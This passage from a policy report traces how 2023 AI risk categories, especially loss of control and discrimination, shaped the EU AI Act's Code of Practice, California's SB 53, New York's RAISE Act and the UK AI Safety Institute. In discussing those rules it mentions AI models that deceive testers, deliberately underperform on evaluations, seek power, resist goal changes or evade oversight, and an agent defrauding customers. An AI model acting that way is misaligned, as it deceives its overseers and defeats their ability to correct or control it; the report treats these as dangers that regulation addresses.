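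China's interim measures never mention misalignment but, unusually, require companies to correct models that produce illegal content. A search for "misalignment" would therefore miss one of the few binding duties in 2023 to change how a model behaves. The table omits the UN advisory body's interim report because the body did not adopt a definitive list of risks.

| Text | Named? | Own category? | Mechanism? | Measure? |
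|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, pause letter | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Yudkowsky in TIME | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hogarth, as summarised by Longreads | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Center for AI Safety, statement | No | No | No | No |
| Andreessen for a16z | Yes, to reject it | Yes | Partly | No |
| Nature editorial | No | No | No | No |
| Gates's July post | No | No | No | No |
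| Schneier and Sanders | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Critch and Russell | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Shevlane and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Weidinger and colleagues, October | Partly | No | No | No |
| Fergusson and colleagues for EPIC | No | No | No | No |
| Kak and Myers West for AI Now | No | No | No | No |
| British white paper | Yes | No | No | Partly |
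| House of Commons committee | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| British summit introduction | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| British discussion paper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| NIST framework | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| White House commitments | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Biden's executive order | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| G7 Hiroshima code | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
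| China's interim measures | No | No | No | Partly |
| China's governance initiative | Yes | No | No | Partly |

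## Why some kinds of risk dominated

Loss of control was one of two main subjects at an international summit in November 2023, but only about 7% of news articles on AI's harms mentioned existential risk. A good explanation of why some risks dominated has to account for both facts, but several popular explanations account for only one.

### Laws, victims and tests

The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggested one possible reason why security, privacy and transparency rank so high in its collection of mostly American documents: officials find it easiest to write about a risk when a law or an agency already deals with it. Biden's executive order fits this explanation well, since it gave work on discrimination to the departments that enforced civil rights law but didn't assign any department to work on AI evading human control. But environmental harm and the concentration of power were among the five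 least-covered subjects in the collection, although many countries have had environmental agencies and competition authorities for decades. An existing agency may make a risk easier to write about only once its staff think of AI as their concern.

No agency was responsible for loss of control, which kept it out of routine documents but gave the British government a reason to hold a summit about it. The government left bias and job loss to other forums because those forums were already discussing them.

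Bias, fraud and deepfakes also had victims by 2023. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) credits investigative journalists with exposing such harms. Its examples are the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. Many entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms from AI, come from newspaper articles, so researchers who consult it will mostly find harms that reporters found first. The database cannot include harms that have not yet happened.

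Whether a risk already had victims only partly explains how much attention it got. No terrorist was known to have built a biological weapon with AI's help, yet Biden's executive order set out its most detailed duties for weapons. Data centres were already using a lot of electricity and water, but environmental risks appeared in only 1.86% of the news articles, about a quarter of the share for existential risks.

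Officials may have focused on weapons because they preferred dangers that someone could test for. A laboratory can ask a model how to make a pathogen and have a biologist mark the answers. Testing a model's motives is harder because, as Shevlane and colleagues warned, a model that recognises the test may behave well on purpose. This probably helps explain why the White House commitments and the Hiroshima code addressed loss of control in the form of self-replication, which testers can observe. A preference for testable dangers can't explain why ministers at the summit discussed a danger that nobody knew how to measure.

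### Drama in the news

Critics often complained that journalists preferred to cover extinction because it was exciting. Some experts had worried about this before ChatGPT was released. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that the vivid thought experiments in books by Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark made superintelligence very easy to talk about, but that this did not make it the greatest risk.

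Economic risks appeared in more than three times as many newspaper articles as existential risks, though existential risks are more dramatic, which suggests that drama did not decide what newspapers covered. It may still have decided the choice of headline, as when City AM led with the British government's statement that it could not rule out an existential threat. Politics may also have mattered, since right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks in 9.1% of their articles and left-leaning ones in 6.8%.

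*Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024) found that only 17,590 of 91,930 news articles about AI, or 19.1%, mentioned any negative effect. This could be because reporters relied heavily on companies for their stories, or because readers were curious about new products.

### Advisers paid by philanthropists

Another explanation is funding. In October 2023, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy was close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and gives high priority to preventing human extinction.

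The fellows' salaries came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit. Senator Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had also given $15.5 million to RAND that spring for work on AI and biosecurity, and $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety some months before the center published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

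Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that this network would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress would turn to AI only once before losing interest, and asked what to do with that one chance.

The funders denied pushing an agenda. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that many of its grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, who had helped introduce the idea of structural risk in 2019, said the institute did not screen applicants for their views on long-term dangers. But Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared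 its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview.

The fellows could certainly raise the subject, but it is less clear what they achieved. In April 2023 a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a network of policy groups that the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up. The email contained a plan for licensing advanced AI, which Alstott said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. Blumenthal and another senator later proposed licences. But Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that efforts to pass federal legislation had stalled.

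Other funders also paid for fellows in the same offices. In December, Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supplied about 35% of the money for six more AI fellows, including some who worked for two of Schumer's allies. The companies said they had no say in who got the jobs. Both programmes filled a gap, because Congress had lost much of its own technical staff. If senators neglected bias, tech companies might have influenced them, as well as philanthropists worried about extinction.

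The money also supported a community that Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, trace to the early 2000s. They describe how online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions drew people in and gave them shared methods and moral convictions. By 2023 its members worked in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so a government that wanted experts on loss of control could find them within weeks. Politico wrote that researchers close to effective altruism largely dominated Britain's work on advanced AI. This explains the summit better than it explains the news coverage, because advisers in London and Washington did not choose what newspapers printed.

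### What companies stood to gain

Critics also suspected that AI companies benefited from warnings about distant danger, which might distract officials from copyright and privacy and lead to licences that only large firms could afford. Raji thought licensing would entrench existing monopolies. Levine predicted instead that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic but spare small firms, which did not build such models. Each could be right at a different time, because a licence that applied only to very large projects would not hinder a start-up until it tried to catch up.

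OpenAI's lobbying is evidence against the simplest form of the suspicion. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents obtained from the European Commission that show what the company requested in private. In September 2022, OpenAI argued that the EU's AI Act should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk", a label that carried strict duties on transparency and human oversight. It also opposed an amendment that would have applied that label to systems whose text or images people might mistake for human work. The European Parliament left the amendment out of the version it approved in June 2023.

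A company that wanted heavy regulation to keep out rivals would hardly have asked for this. But the documents are consistent with a subtler charge, that companies warned about future systems while resisting rules for the ones they sold. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) similarly observed that major companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. The dates weaken the charge a little. OpenAI wrote to the EU eight months before Altman signed the statement on extinction, so that lobbying did not depend on the alarm of 2023.

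Warnings and investment did rise together that year, which made the suspicion plausible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development then worried people. The industry was also divided. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement, and Andreessen ridiculed the fear behind it.

Companies that want lighter rules also have more direct methods. By June 2026, political committees focused on AI had spent $43.3 million on congressional races, according to Michigan Public. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a dozen congressional aides flew to Texas at an industry group's expense to meet companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Companies' interests explain this lobbying well, but they do little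 to explain which risks appeared on the 2023 lists.

### Words that more people could sign

Vague wording made it easier for people with different fears to support the same text. The Center for AI Safety warned of extinction without saying how AI might cause it, and the governments at Bletchley wrote about "issues of control", a phrase mild enough for both the United States and China to accept. The wording alone doesn't prove that the drafters chose it for this reason.

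The word "safety" was just as flexible. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that defining AI safety as every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI conflicts with how researchers and organisations in the field think and talk about it. Kamala Harris, the American vice president, used the broad sense in a speech on the day the Bletchley summit opened, calling for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk". Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, noted that many people applauded Harris for including current harms, but that her speech still tied policy to the idea of safety.

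Others thought the broad sense of "AI safety" hid a real difference. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund called it a "purposeful confusion of terms" that helped people who cared about diversity. But Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint, favoured the wider meaning. A shared term could bring both camps together, but they still had to decide which harms to discuss first.

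### The distraction claim

Many critics went further and argued that attention to extinction harmed the people whom AI was already hurting. Roytburg and Miller (2025) set out this argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Talent, money and attention are limited, so devoting them to unlikely but enormous disasters leaves less for existing harms, which fall most heavily on marginalised communities. Those communities then have to wait for justice until someone has dealt with the speculative dangers.

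Politicians and scholars outside the United States also made versions of the argument. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The article objects that wealthy people in the global North were deciding whose danger counted most. It points to Kenya, where misinformation had done damage before large language models arrived.

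The claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms is about cause and effect, so examples of neglected harms are not enough to prove it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* divides the claim into steps. For example, someone who says that the talk distracts people by increasing hype has to show that hype increased, that the talk caused the increase, and that the extra hype drew effort away from present harms. If any step is doubtful, the claim is unproved, though it may still be true.

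### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one part of the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

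One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a fourth read nothing. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. In the final study, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

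The warnings raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim were true of individuals, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. They rose by 0.18 points in the first study and by a smaller amount in the third, though the smaller rise may have been due to chance.

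One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. The third and largest study found a small, insignificant rise instead. Its participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

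The paper's title is a little stronger than its evidence, which shows no consistent distraction among people who read five headlines. Months of coverage might have a different effect. More importantly, a participant can give both bias and extinction the maximum score, but a senator who spends an afternoon at a forum on doomsday can't spend it on a privacy bill. The experiments measured public concern, so they don't test Venkatasubramanian's worry that Congress would turn to AI only once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

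An earlier attempt to test the claim did look at institutions. Late in 2023 a researcher in AI governance, who was closer to the safety camp, compared several kinds of data from before and after the warnings of that spring:

- *Policy.* Biden's order covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs, and members of Congress had introduced bills on deepfakes, elections and workers' rights. The Bletchley summit was the exception, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk.
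- *Searches.* Google users looked up critics of present harms, and the organisations they worked for, about as often as before or more often. In a statistical model, more interest in existential risk went with less interest in copyright and more in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased software. Most other effects were too small to tell from zero.
- *Funding.* Groups that worked on present harms received major grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations in 2023. On 1 November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for such work.

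None of this is strong evidence, as the researcher admitted. The model left out many possible causes, and foundations can take months to change what they fund. ChatGPT also made almost every AI subject more popular, so interest in bias might have grown even faster without the warnings. But the data do rule out the most extreme version of the claim, in which concern about extinction quickly took money and attention away from everything else.

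Warnings about extinction may not have moved the public much anyway. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages fail.

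### Two fields that rarely met

Two groups of researchers were behind the distraction dispute. People in AI ethics mostly studied fairness, accountability and harms from systems in use, while people in AI safety mostly studied control, alignment and future capabilities. An author's field predicted fairly well which risks they would list.

Roytburg and Miller studied how separate the groups were, using 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category, and that just 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields. The division was less complete than these figures suggest, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields.

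Open hostility was also rare in research papers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score about 3,500 papers on how far they engaged with the other field. The model classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 32 papers as attempts to discredit the other side. Many of the disengaged papers probably had no reason to discuss the dispute, since a paper on a method for reducing bias need not mention superintelligence. Still, someone who followed the quarrel in newspapers in 2023 would have expected far more hostile papers.

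Several scholars tried to bring the fields together. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that the political and social effects of existing AI could make other existential risks worse, even if nobody built a misaligned superintelligence. Lazar and Nelson thought the technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate and called for a "sociotechnical" one, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. Lazar helped organise a meeting on this approach at Stanford two weeks after Bletchley. According to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), the meeting brought together safety researchers and specialists in fairness and accountability.

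*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) calls the division between the two camps a false binary and tries to separate their actual differences from the stereotypes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are more cautious. They doubt that the camps or their philosophies can or should merge, and recommend joint work on problems that both already study, such as how to make models transparent. This is realistic because a regulator who checks a loan program for bias and an engineer who checks a model for deception both need to know why a system gives a particular answer. Joint work won't settle how to divide a limited budget between the two camps.

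### Why summits and newspapers differed

Loss of control was prominent at Bletchley but rare in the news for two reasons. First, no existing institution was responsible for it, so officials had good reason to hold a special meeting about it but little reason to mention it in their routine work, which reporters also cover. Second, it had no victims. A summit can discuss something that has not happened, but a newspaper usually needs an event, such as a fraud or a wrongful arrest.

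A few officials and advisers could decide what ministers would discuss. The subject reached the agenda because they had specialists in the safety community to consult and wording vague enough for rival governments to accept. Philanthropic money made this easier, though how much is unknown. But the safety community could not supply thousands of editors with incidents to report.

The other explanations are weaker. If a taste for drama had decided which risks got attention, extinction would have been near the top of the news as well as the summit's agenda. Company interest doesn't explain why firms disagreed with one another, or why OpenAI's private lobbying concerned the systems it already had. Ease of testing doesn't explain either fact, but it is still the best explanation of why governments that named several dangers gave their most detailed instructions about weapons.

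## How the categories entered later law

A category from 2023 may appear in a later law for several reasons. *Copied wording* is the best evidence of influence, because lawmakers who repeat a distinctive phrase were almost certainly working from the older text. A *shared drafter or institution* is weaker evidence. Someone who helped write a 2023 list and later worked on a law may have used the list's categories there, but may also have failed to persuade colleagues to adopt them. *Resemblance alone* proves little, since two legislatures that worry about AI-assisted bioweapons may have noticed the danger independently.

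### The missing comma in recital 110

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. National governments and the European Parliament added them during the negotiations, according to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026). In *Recital 110*, one of the numbered paragraphs that set out the law's aims, lawmakers described what they feared from such models and credited "international approaches" with having identified the main risks.

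They did not name those approaches, but two are easy to recognise. The list of risks opens with fifteen consecutive words from the Bletchley Declaration, on intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control". The rest follows the G7's Hiroshima code item by item, from weapons to a chain reaction that harms "an entire city".

A punctuation error shows that later texts copied the wording of the July commitments. In that document, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised to consider how AI might help with weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use". The G7 dropped the comma after "design", leaving the meaningless phrase "design acquisition", and Recital 110 of the EU AI Act contains the same mistake.

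The EU had signed the Declaration and taken part in the G7 talks, so the "international approaches" were partly its own. Its lawmakers still made some changes. The G7's item on weapons mentioned "non-state actors", but the recital leaves them out, so its description also covers a government that uses AI to build a weapon. However, the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the copy in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024).

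A recital helps courts to interpret a law but creates no duties. The binding articles are more general. They define *systemic risk* as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. Companies must assess and reduce such risks. The definition doesn't mention control or alignment, so the Bletchley phrase is only an example in the Act.

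Even so, the EU went further than Britain in adopting the phrase. According to the House of Lords Library, Britain has adopted only non-statutory principles on loss of control, by signing international declarations.

### Six risks, then five, then four

The Act left the details to a voluntary code of practice, which a company can follow to show that it is meeting its obligations. The Commission appointed independent experts to write the code, and the process had nearly 1,000 participants, according to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025). The table shows how the list of systemic risks changed.

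| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Listed | Listed | Listed | Mandatory to assess |
| Cyber offence | Listed | Listed | Listed | Mandatory to assess |
| Manipulation | Listed | Listed | Listed | Mandatory to assess |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed, as loss of human oversight | Listed | Mandatory to assess |
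| Automated AI research | Listed | Under loss of human oversight | Under loss of control | Under loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Listed, if illegal | Optional | An example to consider |

This report's list of the six risks in the first draft comes from a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the criteria the experts used to choose risks, including whether a risk was specific to the most advanced models, whether a model's developer could assess the risk, and whether it was recognised in major international documents. Their examples of such documents included the Hiroshima code and the interim report of the UN's advisory body, both from 2023, so appearing on the 2023 lists had become one of the criteria for inclusion in the Code.

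The European Commission published the final *Safety & Security Chapter* on 10 July 2025. The chapter defines loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and lists possible causes, including misalignment, deception, power-seeking, and a model's resistance to changes in its goals. It doesn't describe how training might produce a model that seeks power, but it still explains loss of control in much more detail than the signatories at Bletchley or the G7 had.

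The duties are also firmer. A company that signs must test for each of the four mandatory risks and define measurable levels for each, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must decide in advance which levels it will accept, with a margin for error, and may release the model only if the risk is acceptable. Some requirements address problems specific to loss of control. For example, testers must try to minimise the chance that a model deceives them by deliberately doing badly on tests, a problem Shevlane and colleagues raised in 2023.

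Shevlane and colleagues' paper very probably influenced the Code, which would explain the resemblance. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the group on governance, both co-wrote the paper. The Code also uses the paper's main distinction, an unusual one, between what a model can do and what it tends to do, though the drafters could have found it elsewhere.

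But having a drafter in common doesn't guarantee that a category will survive. Marietje Schaake led the Bletchley roundtable on frontier AI's known harms to society and later chaired the Code's group on governance, yet large-scale discrimination still lost its place.

### Why discrimination became optional

The experts who wrote the second draft had in mind a model that many employers or lenders use to make important decisions. If the model is biased, it can spread the same illegal discrimination to thousands of products. They excluded intentional misuse from this category, so it covered only models that discriminate without anyone intending it. By the British government's reasoning in 2023, such unintended discrimination is a kind of alignment problem.

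In March 2025 the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced a version with a "more streamlined structure". The draft added large-scale discrimination to the list of risks that companies only had to consider, which already included privacy. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, reported that the drafters thought these risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". The drafters mentioned the EU's laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets.

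The other reason was the definition of systemic risk, which requires a risk to be specific to the most advanced models. An old, simple program can reject women's job applications, so the drafters did not regard discrimination as meeting that requirement. Help with designing a pathogen fits the definition better because weaker models are less able to provide it.

The British government had given a similar reason for leaving bias out of the Bletchley summit, but nothing suggests that the drafters borrowed it. Officials who have to limit a list will naturally remove risks that existing laws already cover.

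CDT replied that the other laws leave gaps. Suppose a software company builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's large model, and the model rates applicants lower when they write in a certain dialect. The AI Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk, so the software company must manage the risk of discrimination, but only as far as it can through the design of its own tool. It may be unable to retrain the underlying model. The risk assessments in the law on online platforms apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the law on digital markets doesn't require an assessment of fundamental rights.

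CDT also disputed the claim that bias is unrelated to advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger language models understood African-American English better than smaller ones did but were more prejudiced against its speakers. This is good evidence that progress doesn't automatically remove bias. But smaller models were prejudiced too, so it doesn't prove that discrimination is *specific* to the most advanced models, and the drafters could accept the finding and keep their reading of the Act.

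Critics also blamed lobbying. Torchio and Goodgeri report that companies had privileged access to meetings with the Commission, that foreign companies repeatedly threatened not to sign, and that American officials tried to influence the talks. All this could have encouraged the drafters to shorten the list. But the legal definition better explains why they removed discrimination and kept loss of control, since loss of control is at least as troublesome for a large developer to test.

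Companies that sign the final Code must always assess the four listed risks, as CSET points out. Non-discrimination appears instead among more than a dozen examples that they must draw on when they look for further systemic risks, and a company can conclude that discrimination by its model is not systemic and stop assessing it. Torchio and Goodgeri were too generous when they welcomed this version because, in their view, it no longer distinguished between kinds of systemic risk.

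Companies may still have to report discrimination after it has caused harm, because the Act requires them to report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Commission could also add discrimination to the mandatory list when it reviews the Code, as Torchio and Goodgeri recommended.

### Is "systemic risk" clear enough to enforce?

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argued that the AI Act turns doubt about AI into a legal category without resolving it. The Act's term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the danger that one failure spreads through connected institutions, as in the crisis of 2008. Under the Act, the harm may begin with a model and damage something different, such as an election or a power grid. Engineers can estimate the effects of a faulty medical device fairly well, but nobody has a reliable way to measure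 a threat to democracy.

Carey argued that this vagueness keeps the scientific uncertainty in the law, lets companies decide much of what systemic risk means, and leaves a gap in oversight between models and the products built on them. A chatbot might spread a harm that began in its underlying model and still escape close supervision, because chatbots as such are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Carey concluded that systemic risk was a poor basis for regulating general-purpose AI, not that such AI should go unregulated.

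Another difficulty is that the standard changes as the industry progresses, because a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. A model that could help a terrorist this year could still do so in three years, when better models have overtaken it and it may no longer meet the standard. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) called it a conceptual error to tie systemic risk to such capabilities, and objected that the Code sidelines discrimination and false information as a result.

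The Act does have a simpler test. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. This test is easy to apply but becomes less selective as computing gets cheaper. The chairs of the safety chapter had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the duties on systemic risk. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to update it.

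The Code addresses part of the criticism, because companies no longer have to guess whether loss of control counts, but it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Each signatory sets its own levels and justifies them to the EU's AI Office, which supervises the largest models. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) found that the Code requires thresholds and indicators but gives too little practical guidance on turning them into a working system. Two companies could therefore follow the Code, test equally dangerous models, and reach opposite decisions about release.

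### An order revoked, a threshold kept

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation ended the duty to report tests for self-replication. Three days later he told officials to review everything departments had done under the order, and to suspend or change whatever conflicted with a new policy of American dominance in AI.

The concern about weapons lasted better. In May 2025 Trump told the White House science office to revise or replace the standards for companies that sell made-to-order DNA. Those standards had grown out of Biden's order. No comparable measure existed for deceptive models. This supports the idea that concern about a danger survives a change of government more easily when the danger has its own experts and a practical remedy.

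One number from the order also survived in state bills. Biden's officials had set the reporting threshold at more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". Legislators in California and New York used the same figure and nearly the same phrase to decide which models their bills would cover, but they wrote their own definitions of the harm.

### Three definitions of catastrophe

California's first attempt, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The table compares the harms in the two California bills with those in the New York bill as legislators first passed it.

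| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Critical harm |
| Scale | Mass casualties or, for most categories, $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage |
| CBRN weapons | Creating or using them | Expert-level help in making or releasing them | Creating or using them |
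| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure | By a model without meaningful human oversight | No separate entry |
| Other crimes by a model | With limited human oversight | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful oversight | Without meaningful human intervention |
| Evading control | No separate entry | Separate entry | No separate entry |
| Anything else | Harms of comparable severity | – | – |

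Wiener's two bills treat cyberattacks differently. Under SB 1047, a model that gave a criminal precise instructions for an attack on a power grid could have caused a critical harm. Under SB 53, the attack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. Most of the 2023 lists put cyberattacks under misuse, but SB 53 groups them with actions a system might take by itself.

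The dishonest sales agent could, in principle, count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53. The crimes the law covers include theft by false pretences, so an unsupervised agent that cheated customers out of more than $1 billion in a single incident might qualify. The law doesn't require proof that the agent had aims of its own, because legislators based the test on whether the conduct would be a crime if a person had done it.

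SB 53 is also the only one of the three that lists evading control separately, so its categories resemble the three examples in Biden's order. It goes further than the order by attaching duties to that danger. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight while the company uses it internally. Developers must also tell the state if a model deceives them to defeat their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

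SB 1047 would have imposed a more direct remedy by requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely before they started training it. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. The witnesses from IBM and OpenAI had disagreed about the same point before the Senate in May 2023. SB 53 still singles out large models, but it relies mainly on disclosure.

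New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

These laws share participants as well as wording with the 2023 debate. The Center for AI Safety's political arm was one of the sponsors of SB 1047. In Congress, Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired the 2023 hearings, introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act with Josh Hawley in 2025. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, list that bill with SB 53 and the EU's Code as frameworks that address loss of control and impose obligations. Blumenthal had heard Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio warn about loss of control in sworn testimony, which may well have influenced the bill, but the link is still only that he took part in both the hearings and the bill.

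The state definitions leave out discrimination, privacy, copyright and job loss. A biased hiring program would not meet them, no matter how many applicants it rejected, because biased hiring neither kills people nor is one of the listed crimes. California regulates biased hiring software separately, through civil rights rules on automated employment decisions that took effect in October 2025. No equivalent rules cover job loss, since replacing workers with software is normally legal.

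### European enforcement in late 2026

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, except for the article on fines. Torchio and Goodgeri report that the AI Office also announced a year's grace for signatories of the Code that released new models. Both delays ended in August 2026, and the Commission can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market before the rules took effect, companies have until August 2027 to comply. By September 2025 most Western developers had supported the Code or said they would, and among the largest companies only Meta had refused.

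The AI Office may still learn of a model's risks too late. Signatories send it a full report only around the time of release, although a model could evade its developer's control months earlier, inside the laboratory. Torchio and Goodgeri wanted interim reports before release and the return of whistleblower protections, which the drafters had removed from the final text. The Code's chairs recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

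The Act addresses discrimination largely through its separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or lending. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for uses of this kind. Eight months earlier, the drafters had made discrimination an optional category in the Code, partly because other rules would deal with it, and the high-risk rules are the most relevant of those.

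## How the categories shaped safety institutes, summits and scientific reports

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and both have since dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain's institute still studies loss of control, but the American institute's published remit does not mention it.

### Britain's institute changes its name

In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers gave the new body four subjects for its first evaluations:

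1. *dual-use capabilities*, such as help with cybercrime, weapons or disinformation;
2. *societal impacts*, including bias, discrimination, privacy harms and damage to democracy;
3. *system safety and security*, or how easily people can break a model's safeguards;
4. *loss of control*, including whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene.

Three of the four match the headings of the government's October 2023 discussion paper, which the AI Safety Institute cited when it explained its approach to testing. This is one of the clearest cases of 2023 categories becoming part of an institution's work, although the institute could not certify a system as safe or block its release.

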